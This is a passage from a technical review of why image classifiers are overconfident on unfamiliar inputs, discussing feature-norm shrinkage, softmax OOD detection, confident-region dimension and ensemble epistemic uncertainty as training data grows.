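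They tested this in a four-layer network on increasingly rotated MNIST digits and in a residual network on increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the rotation or noise increased, $W\phi(x)$ in the later layers became shorter relative to its length on training inputs, and a smaller share of the features lay in the strongest directions of $W$. When they set the signal to zero at a late layer, so that only the biases contributed to the output, the output was close to the OCS. They found similar trends in an ImageNet network tested on sketches and renditions, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

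Suppose ten classes have equal biases, and a familiar image gives the predicted class a logit 6 higher than each of the others, so the confidence is 0.978. If an unfamiliar image produces a last-layer feature vector with the same direction but half the length, the difference is 3 and the confidence is 0.69. At a quarter of the length the confidence is 0.33, and at zero length it is 0.1.

With two classes in a ratio of nine to one, the biases alone give the common class a logit 2.2 higher than the rare class. As the features' contribution in favour of the rare class shrinks from 6 to 3, 1.5 and 0, the probability of that class falls from 0.978 to 0.69, 0.33 and 0.1. The network's confidence falls at first but ends at 0.9 in the common class, so weaker features don't always mean lower confidence.

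*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) had already reported that the features of OOD inputs concentrate around one point, provided the inputs are of limited size. This would be expected if the signal from the input fades and the biases remain.

### What the theory proves

Kang and colleagues' proofs cover a narrower case than their experiments. The proofs concern ReLU networks with two classes, inputs of length at most 1 and an exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy for correctly classified examples. The networks have no biases, except in one result about a final bias. They are trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps until they fit every training example.

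In deep and wide networks, this kind of training favours weight matrices that respond almost entirely to a single direction. Suppose that at some layer the part of an unfamiliar input's features in that direction has an average length of at most $\epsilon$. The theorem then limits the average size of the network's output, up to constant factors, to

$$C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right)$$

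where $L$ is the number of layers, $C_0$ is a limit on the product of the layers' norms and $C_2$ is another constant.

As stated, the theorem doesn't show that the output becomes small. Even if $\epsilon$ is zero, the second term approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, and 1 is also the smallest output that the theorem's setting requires on a training example. The proof contains a sharper expression that does approach zero as layers are added, so a stronger theorem may be possible. Kang and colleagues also infer from their measurements, rather than prove, that unfamiliar features don't align with the favoured direction.

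Another result is that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. If these examples have the same class balance as the whole training set, the bias approximates the OCS. If they are split evenly between the two classes, the bias is zero and favours neither class, even when 90% of the training set belongs to one.

### Inputs that do not follow the pattern

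Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. They altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The network's predictions were farther from the optimal constant solution (OCS) on the altered digits than on ordinary ones, and its feature vectors were longer in every layer measured.

The other exception is a network trained to estimate age from faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the OCS, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away and made the feature vectors longer. The network also predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noisy images were unfamiliar but contained plenty of the texture that the network used to estimate age.

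*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) cites earlier reports that unseen images tend to produce shorter feature vectors, but notes that fooling images and adversarial attacks can still activate a network's filters.

Recent evidence suggests that exceptions are common among ordinary photographs too. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared feature lengths in a range of ImageNet models, with and without pretraining on other data. Photographs from NINCO, a dataset that contains none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet photographs, while noise images tended to have shorter ones. Müller and Hein point out that the earlier observations came mostly from simple, heavily trained networks.

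They also suggest that black or single-coloured images have short feature vectors because they contain little variation and so activate the network weakly. Feature length may therefore partly reflect how much detail an image contains, whether or not it is familiar. This could also contribute to Kang and colleagues' result on sketches, which have less colour and texture than photographs. NINCO photographs have as much detail as ImageNet ones, so a lack of detail would not shorten their feature vectors.

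These measurements weaken the claim that shrinking features explain OOD behaviour in general, at least for current ImageNet models. They don't show that the models are more confident on NINCO than on ImageNet, because confidence depends on the feature vector's direction as well as its length.

Predictions can also converge to a constant for a different reason. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses prior-data fitted networks, transformers that take a whole training table as input along with the new row to classify. If a new row is so unfamiliar that the network's attention spreads almost evenly over the training rows, the prediction no longer depends on the new row. The even spread is an idealised assumption, and the argument for it covers only one layer of attention.

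### Why softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images moderately well

Pearce and colleagues set out to explain why detectors based on softmax typically have an AUROC between 75% and 99%, even though nothing in softmax is designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Methods designed to capture uncertainty usually add only 1 to 5 percentage points.

Part of their answer is the arrangement of the last layer. In networks ranging from LeNet to an ImageNet model, the class weight vectors had similar lengths and were roughly evenly spaced. With $K$ classes, perfectly even spacing gives any two vectors a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, so the vectors for three classes are 120 degrees apart. This spacing leaves wide regions between the classes where confidence is low.

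One experiment used LeNet, trained on three MNIST digits, to test whether the spacing between the last layer's weight vectors affects OOD detection. The vectors were either frozen in various arrangements or left free to train, and the OOD inputs were images of clothes from Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy was above 99% in every case. AUROC was 98.9% with evenly spaced vectors and 98.6% with trained vectors, but only 69.5% to 73.6% with three uneven arrangements.

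Pearce and colleagues also argue that deep networks filter for the features that distinguish their classes, which is why unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter feature vectors. In one network trained on three digits, the six images of digits they show had feature vectors between 8.1 and 10.0 long and confidences that round to 1.0. Four images of clothes had vectors between 1.3 and 3.9 long and confidences from 0.56 to 0.99.

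They combine the two effects in a simplified formula, where $z$ is the feature vector and $\theta$ is its angle to the nearest class vector:

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left(-\|z\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right)}$$

The formula assumes that the class vectors are evenly spaced and ignores their length, so it is better for ranking inputs than for predicting exact values. For one clothing image, whose feature vector had a length of 2.4 and a cosine of 0.27, the formula gives a confidence of 0.76, while the measured confidence was 0.68. With the same cosine and a length of 9, it would give 0.998, so a long feature vector can produce high confidence even when it points in an unusual direction.

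In Pearce and colleagues' benchmark of five datasets, feature direction was somewhat better than feature length for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The cosine alone had an average AUROC of 89.8%, compared with 86.3% for length alone and 87.7% for softmax confidence. This may help explain why softmax confidence can still detect some unfamiliar photographs in models where feature length is misleading.

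They also looked for high-confidence inputs without using an existing OOD dataset. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and ran it on about 134 million ($2^{27}$) random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but contained recognisable parts of that digit. This supports the idea of a filter, although the sample covered a tiny fraction of the $2^{81}$ possible patterns. In a separate test on digits and clothes, adding convolutional layers improved detection even after accuracy had stopped rising, which suggests that depth makes the filter more selective.

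The filter fails when an unfamiliar image happens to contain the right features. One network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, classified MNIST digits as ankle boots. The four digits shown each had a confidence that rounds to 1.0, and their feature vectors were about as long as those of real clothing. This is the overlap that, on average, cost Pearce and colleagues' detectors more AUROC than extrapolation did. The balance between the two varies widely between training sets:

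| Training data | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguous training images | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.7 points | 1.5 points |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.3 points | 6.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 points | 10.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 points | 17.5 points |

Overlap is the larger problem for the three networks trained on colour photographs, while extrapolation is the larger problem for the two trained on simple greyscale images. Pearce and colleagues do not claim that softmax probabilities are calibrated.

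### How this fits with the ReLU theorem

The same network's confidence can approach 100% as an input is scaled up, while its output moves towards a constant as images are corrupted. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the logits are $Vx + a$. Hein and colleagues multiply $x$ by ever larger numbers, so $Vx$ grows until $a$ has a negligible effect. Kang and colleagues change an image's content without scaling it up, which usually weakens the input's contribution to the output until the constant part accounts for most of it.

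The networks in Kang and colleagues' theory can give low confidence on an unfamiliar input and high confidence on a magnified version of it. These networks have no biases, so multiplying the input by 50 multiplies the logit by 50. An unfamiliar input with a logit of 0.2 has a confidence of 0.55, but the magnified version has a logit of 10 and a confidence of 0.99995. The theory excludes this case by limiting inputs to a length of 1, much as real images have a limited range of pixel values.

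Keeping pixel values within the valid range doesn't guarantee low confidence. Searches for fooling images find valid images that networks classify with near-certainty, and Kang and colleagues' altered digits were also valid images. A search can adjust pixels until the features align with a class, but ordinary blur or rotation rarely produces that alignment. There are also exceptions that involve no search. For example, Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was more confident on plain noise than on CIFAR-100 photographs.

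Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two results differently. They point out that softmax outputs can't grow without limit, that normalisation layers keep activations bounded, and that a network's output on distant high-dimensional inputs depends on little more than its biases. But softmax outputs are also bounded in the ReLU theorem, where confidence still approaches 1. Normalisation doesn't seem necessary, since Kang and colleagues found that features also shrink in networks without it. The point about biases is more convincing, but it depends on how an input becomes distant, because scaling up an image's pixel values makes the biases matter less.

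### What a larger training set could change

Neither Kang and colleagues nor Pearce and colleagues varied only the number of training examples. Pearce and colleagues did fine-tune an ImageNet model on five small datasets of 534 to 4,000 images, and using softmax confidence to detect out-of-distribution images gave an average AUROC of 99.0%. Good detection is therefore possible with a small labelled dataset, but these networks had already learned from ImageNet, and the test images were easy to tell apart, such as satellite photographs and flowers.

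The constant itself would hardly change with more data. In a sample from two equally common classes, the class frequencies typically differ from one half by about 0.07 if the sample has 50 examples and about 0.007 if it has 5,000.

It is harder to predict how close a network's outputs would come to that constant. Kang and colleagues measured the length of unfamiliar features relative to familiar ones, but confidence depends on the absolute size of the logits. In the example with ten classes, features a quarter of the usual length gave a lead of 1.5 and a confidence of 0.33. If a larger training set led to weights that doubled every lead, the same image would have a lead of 3 and a confidence of 0.69, even with features still a quarter of the usual length. The features would have to shrink to an eighth of the usual length to keep confidence at 0.33.

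More data could have that effect if the network learned features more specific to its classes, because fewer unfamiliar images would activate them. It could also have the opposite effect if the network needed additional features to classify rarer training examples and unfamiliar images shared those features.

Kang and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed limit, $C_0$, on the product of the layers' norms. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to the number of training examples. If $C_0$ has to grow with it, the theorem allows proportionally larger outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Ziomek and colleagues' guaranteed limit on the output of networks with layer normalisation also grows in proportion to the number of training examples when the other terms stay the same. They caution that this is a worst-case limit and may be far from typical behaviour.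 Both results allow larger outputs as the training set grows, but neither implies that they will occur.

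## Experiments that change only the number of training examples

The most direct way to test whether overconfidence grows with the training set is to train the same kind of network on increasing numbers of examples from one source and measure its confidence on the same unfamiliar inputs each time. Few researchers have done this. Dey, De Silva and colleagues (*Out-of-distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Polytopes*, 2022) ran the test on simulated two-dimensional data. Confidence outside the training region was close to 1 at all sample sizes, which left almost no room for an increase. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, 2022) used real photographs and found that the regions a network confidently assigns to each class grew with the training set. However, they searched for these regions rather than measuring average confidence on a fixed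 set of unfamiliar images.

### Simulations with two classes in a plane

Dey and colleagues argue that an intelligent system should become more aware of its limits as it gains experience, and that most machine learning models don't. They say that adding training data improves a model's predictions among the training points, but its predictions far from them remain highly confident. They don't claim that this confidence increases with more data.

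The researchers simulated five problems, each with two classes of points inside a square that runs from −1 to 1 on both axes. The unfamiliar inputs lie outside this square, up to a distance of 5 along each axis. The researchers compared networks with four hidden layers of ten ReLU units to random forests of 500 trees. They repeated the experiment 45 times and plotted the median confidence inside and outside the square against the sample size. Because a formula generates the data, a larger sample doesn't introduce new classes, cameras or labelling habits.

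The table gives the AUROC when confidence is used to tell points inside the square from points outside it.

| Problem | The two classes | AUROC, network | AUROC, forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian XOR | clusters in four corners, with opposite corners in the same class | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Spiral | two interleaved spirals | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Circle | rings with radii of 0.75 and 1 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Sine wave | points along a sine curve and along a cosine curve | 0.29 | 0.86 |
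| Polynomial | points along $y = x$ and along $y = x^3$ | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Outside the square, the networks and the forests both had a mean maximum confidence (MMC) close to 1. OOD calibration error (OCE) treats 0.5 as the correct confidence there because the two classes are equally common, so both methods had an OCE close to 0.5, the worst possible value. A modified network proposed by Dey and colleagues had an MMC near 0.5 on the same points. Inside the square, it was less confident than the ordinary network until the sample size was large.

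All five network AUROCs are below 0.5, so the networks were usually more confident outside the square than inside it. On the circle problem, the outside point had the higher confidence in about 98% of pairs. Most of the image networks in earlier sections were instead less confident on unfamiliar photographs. The difference makes sense if the simulated points behave like the magnified images in Hein and colleagues' theorem. A two-dimensional point becomes unfamiliar only by moving away from the square, and the differences between a ReLU network's logits keep growing as the point moves.

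The exact figures may be unreliable. For the circle problem, Dey and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.02, but they also report that 87% of the outside points passed the confidence threshold that 95% of the inside points passed. The other 13% must then have lower confidence than 95% of the inside points, which alone would make the AUROC at least 0.12. The figures for the polynomial problem are inconsistent in the same way. These inconsistencies don't affect the finding that confidence outside the square was close to 1.

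### Why a confidence close to 1 can hide a trend

Suppose a network trained on 100 points has an average confidence (MMC) of 0.98 on out-of-distribution inputs, and one trained on 10,000 points has 0.9998. MMC has risen by only 0.02, which would be hard to see on a plot. But with two classes, the corresponding gap between the logits has more than doubled, from 3.9 to 8.5. If larger training sets do make the logits steeper, MMC is a poor way to detect it once confidence is close to 1. The average gap between the logits would show the change much better, but Dey and colleagues don't report it.

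The choice of test points makes the ceiling harder to avoid. If they were spread evenly over the area outside the training square, 87.5% of them would be more than twice as far from the center as the square's edge on at least one axis. A difference between small and large training sets would be easiest to see just outside the square, where the gaps between logits have had less distance to grow, but points there count for little in an average over the whole area.

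On some of these problems, even a perfect model of the two classes would be nearly certain outside the square. In Gaussian XOR, each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.25 and is centred 0.5 from both axes. If the clusters were not cut off at the edge of the square, Bayes' rule would give a point in the outer area a logit gap of about 16 times its distance from the nearer axis. At a distance of 0.25, the gap is 4 and the confidence is 0.98. About 92% of the outer area is farther than that from both axes, so a model with the exact cluster shapes would have a confidence above 0.98 there.

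There is therefore no reason to expect a larger sample to make a network less confident in the outer area. The network's near-certainty there counts as an error only because Dey and colleagues treat those points as belonging to neither class.

The simulations are good evidence that more training data doesn't eliminate overconfidence far from the training set, but they provide almost no evidence that it makes the overconfidence worse. The results for ReLU networks in *Calibrated and uncertain?* suggest the same.

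### Later versions that varied distance

Dey and colleagues revised this work several times and changed the design in later versions. *Deep Discriminative to Kernel Density Networks for Calibrated Inference* (Dey, LeVine and colleagues, 2022) still varies the sample size in tests inside the training region, but in tests outside it, the researchers fixed the training set at 1,000 points and varied the distance instead. They rescaled the data so that the farthest training point was at distance 1 from the origin, and measured average confidence on 1,000 test points at each of a series of increasing distances.

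This avoids averaging near and distant points together, but it no longer measures the effect of sample size. A sixth simulation in the same paper varied the number of input features and kept the training set at 5,000 points and the OOD inputs at a radius of 20.

The paper also includes 45 tabular datasets from OpenML-CC18, a public benchmark collection. Dey and colleagues left out datasets with missing values or categorical features, and one on which their models did no better than chance. They trained models on increasingly large samples and tracked classification error and calibration on familiar inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, they again placed 1,000 points at each of several distances, from 1 to 5 times that of the farthest training example.

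Their main summary of the tabular results would be hard to use for the question of sample size in any case, because it reports relative improvement. The improvement is 0.75 if an ordinary network has an OCE of 0.4 and the modified one has 0.1, but also if the two errors are 0.2 and 0.05. A constant improvement could therefore hide a large change in the ordinary network's confidence, and a rising one could mean either that the ordinary network got worse or that the modified one got better.

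### How people judged the same kind of points

Dey and colleagues gave the spiral and Gaussian XOR problems to 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to find out what a sensible answer outside the data would look like. They excluded 24 who failed attention checks or skipped too many trials, leaving 126. In each of 100 trials, a participant saw 100 labelled points inside the training square and a new point up to 3 units from the centre on each axis, and estimated their confidence about the new point's class.

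Dey and colleagues plotted the average answers for the spiral problem along a line through the centre. Far from the labelled points, the average was around 0.5. A random forest and a ReLU network with one hidden layer were both more confident outside the training square than inside it.

An average of 0.5 could mean that most people were unsure, or that half were sure of one class and half of the other, much as several overconfident networks can have an uncertain average. The spread of individual answers would distinguish the two cases. Guessing is also hard on the spiral, because the pattern has no obvious continuation beyond the square. In Gaussian XOR, a person who assumed that each corner's class continued outward could have reached the same confident answers as the network.

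Participants always saw 100 labelled points, so the experiment can't show whether people become more cautious about unfamiliar inputs as they see more examples, and Dey and colleagues' opening claim about experience remains an assumption for humans. The experiment does show that lower confidence far from the data is also a natural response to a two-class problem, because people looking at a scatter plot can see that the new point is far from the others.

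### Searching random slices of image space

CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Random sampling would almost never find the small regions of this space where a network is confident of a particular class, so Fort and colleagues measured how many degrees of freedom a search needs to find one.

They started from a training image, say of a cat, and chose $d$ random directions in which the image could change. The images reachable by combining these directions form a $d$-dimensional slice of the input space. Within the slice, they adjusted the image by gradient descent to make the network as confident as possible in a different target class, say "truck". They repeated this ten times for each $d$, with new directions and new starting images, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. From the curve they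 calculated $d^*$, the slice dimension at which the probability of the target class reaches 50%.

Counting dimensions links $d^*$ to the size of the region. Two randomly placed flat sets almost always meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random plane almost always meets a given line, but a second random line almost never does. If random slices of dimension 20 are just large enough to meet the "truck" region, the region behaves like a flat set of dimension $3072 - 20 = 3052$, which Fort and colleagues call its effective dimension.

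Real confident regions aren't flat, so the argument needs a measure of size that works for any shape. They project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting image, which keeps its directions and discards its distance. For the resulting set $S$, the Gaussian width is

$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\max_{x \in S}\, g^\top x$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal values. It measures how far the set extends, on average, in a random direction. For a single point the width is 0, and for an $n$-dimensional flat set through the centre it is about $\sqrt{n}$, so $w(S)^2$ can serve as a dimension. Gordon's escape theorem, a result in high-dimensional geometry, then limits how often a random slice $A$ hits a small set in a space of $D$ dimensions:

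$$\Pr(A \text{ misses } S) \;\geq\; 1 - \tfrac{7}{2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{18}\left(\sqrt{D-d} - w(S)\right)^2\right)$$

This holds when $w(S)$ is below $\sqrt{D-d}$. Fort and colleagues treat the point where the two are equal as the transition from missing to hitting, which gives $w(S)^2 = D - d^*$. The theorem is less precise. If more than half of all 10-dimensional slices hit a region, the theorem guarantees only that the region's effective dimension is above roughly 2,400, while the formula gives 3,062. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing networks than for measuring the exact dimension of one region.

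For a residual network that classified over 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the region assigned to each of the ten classes had an effective dimension above 3,000. Changing an image along fewer than 72 random directions was enough to make the network assign it to any other class with a probability of 50%. By contrast, about 98 dimensions account for 90% of the variation between the photographs in one class. Most of the inputs that a network labels "truck" therefore look nothing like a truck, which fits with how easily other researchers found fooling images.

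Two separately trained copies of the network gave consistent dimensions, so it is reasonable to compare networks trained on different amounts of data, even with only a few networks for each amount.

### Confident regions grew with the training set

Fort and colleagues trained two residual networks at each of six training set sizes: 250, 500, 1,500, 5,000, 15,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Every network classified its own training set perfectly. As the training set grew, $d^*$ fell, so the effective dimension of the confident regions rose, from well below 3,072 for the smallest sets to close to 3,072 for the largest. This trend held for every class.

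Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, raised the dimension further. Fort and colleagues treat augmentation as an imitation of a larger dataset. The two differ somewhat, because altered copies teach a network to ignore particular changes, while new photographs add objects and scenes it has not seen.

The researchers hypothesize that more training images allow the network to join regions that used to be separate. With 250 images, or about 25 per class, the network may surround each small group of trucks with its own region of high confidence. With 5,000 trucks, some images fall between those regions, and a network that labels everything between two trucks as "truck" connects them. A search that starts from a cat would then have many more ways to reach the truck region.

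If this is right, the regions grow mostly between the training images. That would matter more for near-OOD inputs than for inputs far from all the training data. An unfamiliar kind of vehicle, for example, could lie between trucks and cars. But projecting a region onto the sphere discards distance, so one can't tell from the dimensions alone whether the region grew between the training images or beyond them.

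In the same paper, Fort and colleagues also shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10 at random and trained a network until it fitted them all. The confident regions had a lower dimension than with the real labels, although the images, their number and the training accuracy were the same. Large regions therefore require labels that follow a pattern the network can extend from one image to the next, not just a large training set.

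The regions contracted when the labels were shuffled, so their growth with real data is probably not just a side effect of larger weights. Shuffling gives many similar images different labels, which probably narrows the margins. In theory, narrower margins require larger weights, so the weights probably grow too. If region size depended mainly on how steeply the logits rise, the regions should have expanded.

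Wider networks had larger confident regions, even with the same training data. Ensembles had smaller ones. When Fort and colleagues averaged the probabilities of several networks, $d^*$ rose roughly in proportion to the number of networks, at least for small ensembles. If a single network needed 20 random directions, an ensemble of three would need about 60. This is probably because the long, thin areas of high confidence seen in plots of two-dimensional slices point in different directions in different networks, so they disappear in the average.

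Ensembles also tend to be more accurate than single networks. Averaging networks was the only way of improving accuracy in these experiments that also made the confident regions smaller. Accuracy can therefore improve without the confident regions expanding, although they did expand when the improvement came from more data.

### Larger regions do not imply higher average confidence

The search measures how easily the network's output can be changed to a chosen class, while MMC measures the network's confidence in whichever class it scores highest. So although a larger part of the input space now gets a confident label, this result isn't direct evidence that more data make networks more overconfident.

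A network trained on 250 images could be 99% confident in "cat" for almost everything near a cat photograph, including noise and patterns. A search for "truck" starting from that photograph would have difficulty, so the truck region would appear small even though the network is overconfident on nearly every image along the way. With a network trained on 50,000 images, the same search might easily reach an image that the network classifies as "truck" with probability 0.6, while its confidence on unfamiliar photographs averages 0.7. The second network would have larger regions and a lower MMC. Nobody has shown that real networks behave like this, but the measurements don't rule it out.

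The threshold of 50% is also fairly low. It guarantees that the target class is the network's top choice, but it is well below the 80% confidence that Hein and colleagues measured for a ten-class network on house numbers. Fort and colleagues used higher thresholds in some other experiments, but their results on training set size use 50%.

Effective dimension can also rise greatly while confident inputs remain rare. Suppose the confident region consists of all directions from the starting image that are within 80 degrees of a fixed direction. In 3,072 dimensions, this region has an effective dimension of about 2,979, and a slice with 93 random directions has an even chance of reaching it. But fewer than one in $10^{21}$ random directions lies in the region, because nearly all of them are within a few degrees of perpendicular to the fixed direction.

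| Angle of the region | Effective dimension | Slice dimension needed | Share of random directions inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 degrees | about 2,979 | about 93 | less than 1 in $10^{21}$ |
| 85 degrees | about 3,049 | about 23 | less than 1 in a million |

Widening the region to 85 degrees brings its dimension close to the maximum and makes random images many billions of times more likely to fall in it, but it would still have no visible effect on their average confidence. Photographs of house numbers aren't random directions, so neither column of dimensions indicates how confident a network would be on them.

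The slices also extend beyond valid pixel values. Fort and colleagues describe no limit on how far the search may move along each direction, and because the projection ignores distance, a confident region far outside the range of real images counts as much as a nearby one at the same angle. Hein and colleagues' theorem implies that a ReLU network becomes nearly certain far enough along most rays through its input space. Some of the measured dimension may reflect this rather than behaviour on possible images, though a search that starts from a photograph could stop well before reaching such distant inputs.

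Some growth in these regions is desirable. A network trained on 250 images misclassifies many ordinary photographs of trucks, and its truck region has to expand to include them, along with blurred or noisy ones, if it is to classify them correctly with high confidence. In a separate experiment, Fort and colleagues trained wide residual networks of 11 widths, each from 15 random starting points, and tested them on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Networks with higher-dimensional regions lost less accuracy. All of these networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the result does not show what causes the link, but it suggests that large regions often contain images that the network labels correctly.

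Overconfidence depends on whether the expansion also includes more images that belong to none of the ten classes. The search can't show this, because it includes no check on whether the images it finds resemble anything and no natural OOD images to compare them with.

Fort and colleagues also used this technique to search for inputs to which a network trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set gives all ten classes equal probability, the response that the OCE convention prescribes for unfamiliar images. Repeating the search for the networks trained on 250 to 50,000 images would show whether such inputs become harder to find as the training set grows. If both the confident and the uncertain regions became easier to reach, the trend would suggest increasing flexibility more than increasing overconfidence.

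### More data or more training

Neither set of experiments fully separates the number of examples from the amount of training. Fort and colleagues' standard recipe trains the residual network for 200 epochs. If the networks in the comparison followed it, those trained on 50,000 images received 200 times as many weight updates as those trained on 250. Dey and colleagues specify the optimiser and learning rate for their simulations but not the number of epochs or updates, so it is unknown how much the amount of training varied with the number of examples.

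The amount of training clearly affects the size of confident regions. Fort and colleagues followed networks during training on a fixed dataset. Confident inputs became hard to find midway through training, but the regions expanded again for every class towards the end. A network trained on fewer images might therefore have smaller confident regions only because it received fewer updates.

All the networks fitted their training sets perfectly, which makes it somewhat less likely that the small-sample networks stopped in the middle phase. But perfect accuracy is compatible with very different levels of confidence. Accuracy is 100% whether the correct logit leads each of the nine others by 0.1 or by 10 on every training image, but confidence is 0.11 in the first case and 0.9996 in the second. Training every network to the same lead, as Nagarajan and Kolter did, would avoid this problem.

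Extra updates don't necessarily increase confidence. With weight decay, which Fort and colleagues used, each update also shrinks the weights slightly, so a network that receives 200 times as many updates goes through 200 times as many of these reductions. Whether the weights grow or shrink overall depends on the learning rate, the strength of the decay and how well the network already fits its data.

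Matching the number of updates has the opposite drawback, since the networks with small training sets would then see each image far more often.

A convincing experiment would therefore use both schedules. It could train ten networks at each of the six sizes that Fort and colleagues chose, five under equal epochs and five under equal updates, with each smaller training set contained in the next. The resulting 60 networks would be small by current standards. Each would classify the same unfamiliar images, some similar to the training data and some very different, and the researchers would report both MMC and the gaps between the logits, in case confidence is near its maximum. If MMC moved in the same direction under both schedules, the number of updates could not easily explain the change.

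None of the single-network experiments described here meets that standard. Dey and colleagues' simulations measure confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but only in two dimensions and with confidence close to its maximum. Fort and colleagues vary the number of real photographs over a factor of 200, with two networks per size, but measure how easily a search can reach each class. For natural OOD images, these experiments don't even show whether a single network's average confidence rises or falls as its training set grows.

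## Experiments with ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks

The networks in an ensemble can give different predictions for an image even when each of them is confident. This disagreement is a warning sign that a single network cannot provide. It usually falls as the training set grows, but in some experiments it rises first, and in some ensembles it is lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

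### How several predictions give three uncertainties

The members of a deep ensemble learn from the same data but start from different random weights, so their predictions differ somewhat. Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards, so running the same image through the network 30 times gives 30 slightly different predictions.

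In both cases, the entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty, which splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Suppose two networks classify an image as cat or dog:

| | Probability of cat | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| Second network | 0.3 | 0.611 |
| Average prediction | 0.6 | 0.673 |

The aleatoric part is the average of 0.325 and 0.611, which is 0.468 nats. That leaves 0.205 nats of epistemic uncertainty. The networks' confidences are 0.9 and 0.7, but the ensemble's is 0.6 because the two networks favour different classes.

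Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested three expectations about epistemic uncertainty and found exceptions to all of them. Like Valdenegro-Toro, they expected it to fall as the training set grows and to be higher on OOD inputs than on ID ones. They also expected it to rise with the number of parameters, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

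### When more data increased disagreement

Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18s, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and measured epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 test images. Uncertainty rose with training set size up to about a thousand images, then fell. With large training sets, uncertainty was higher for test images that the ensemble misclassified, which makes it useful as a warning of errors, but with small ones it was about the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

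They then varied network size too, using multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of fully connected layers. In theory, epistemic uncertainty should fall with more training data and rise with network size, so it should peak for large networks trained on few images. On MNIST digits, it fell with more data, but it also fell as the networks got larger. On CIFAR-10, it followed neither prediction consistently. It was low for large networks with few training images, and highest along a diagonal from small networks with little data to large networks with a lot of data.

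The OOD inputs were images of clothes for the MNIST networks and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks. The MNIST networks were more uncertain about clothes than about digits at every combination of network size and training set size. Large CIFAR-10 networks had less epistemic uncertainty about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images only when trained on little data, and small ones only when trained on a lot. In both cases, using epistemic uncertainty to detect the house numbers gave an AUROC below 0.5.

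The small networks' results are more worrying for anyone who expects more data to help, and Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for them. All ten networks may have confidently assigned house numbers to the same wrong class, or they may all have given nearly equal probabilities to every class, in line with the drift that Kang and colleagues observed. Epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero in either case. Distinguishing the two would require the networks' confidence, which the paper doesn't report.

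Uncertainty may be low with little data partly because the networks received fewer updates. The CIFAR-10 MLPs trained for 200 epochs regardless of training set size, so a network with 1% of the images received about 1% of the updates. Networks whose weights have barely changed since initialization often give all classes similar probabilities, so ten such networks agree with each other.

### How often more data reduced disagreement

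In a follow-up study, Fellaji and colleagues counted how often the expectations held. They trained MLPs on between 0.5% and 100% of each of three training sets, with each larger subset containing all the smaller ones. The MLPs had two hidden layers, ranging in size from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024. For house numbers and CIFAR-10, the MLPs received features from a pretrained ResNet-34 instead of raw pixels.

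The table shows how often a step to the next larger training set lowered average epistemic uncertainty on familiar test images.

| Method | MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | 91.67% | 76.67% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78.33% | 55% | 38.33% |
| Evidential deep learning | 91.67% | 88.33% | 91.67% |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88.33% | 41.67% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 96.67% | 98.33% |

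Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a distribution over class probabilities. Label smoothing mixes a small amount of the uniform distribution over classes into every training label. This pulls all the predictions towards uniform, which probably explains why dropout with label smoothing did worst, because with little data not much else makes the predictions differ.

For deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, more data lowered epistemic uncertainty in only 41.67% of steps, which corresponds to 25 of 60. This count ignores the size of each change. Judging from the percentages, the 60 steps were probably 12 for each of five network sizes. If so, each step enlarged the training set by only about 56%. If uncertainty hardly depended on the amount of data, random differences between training runs would make it rise in about half of such steps.

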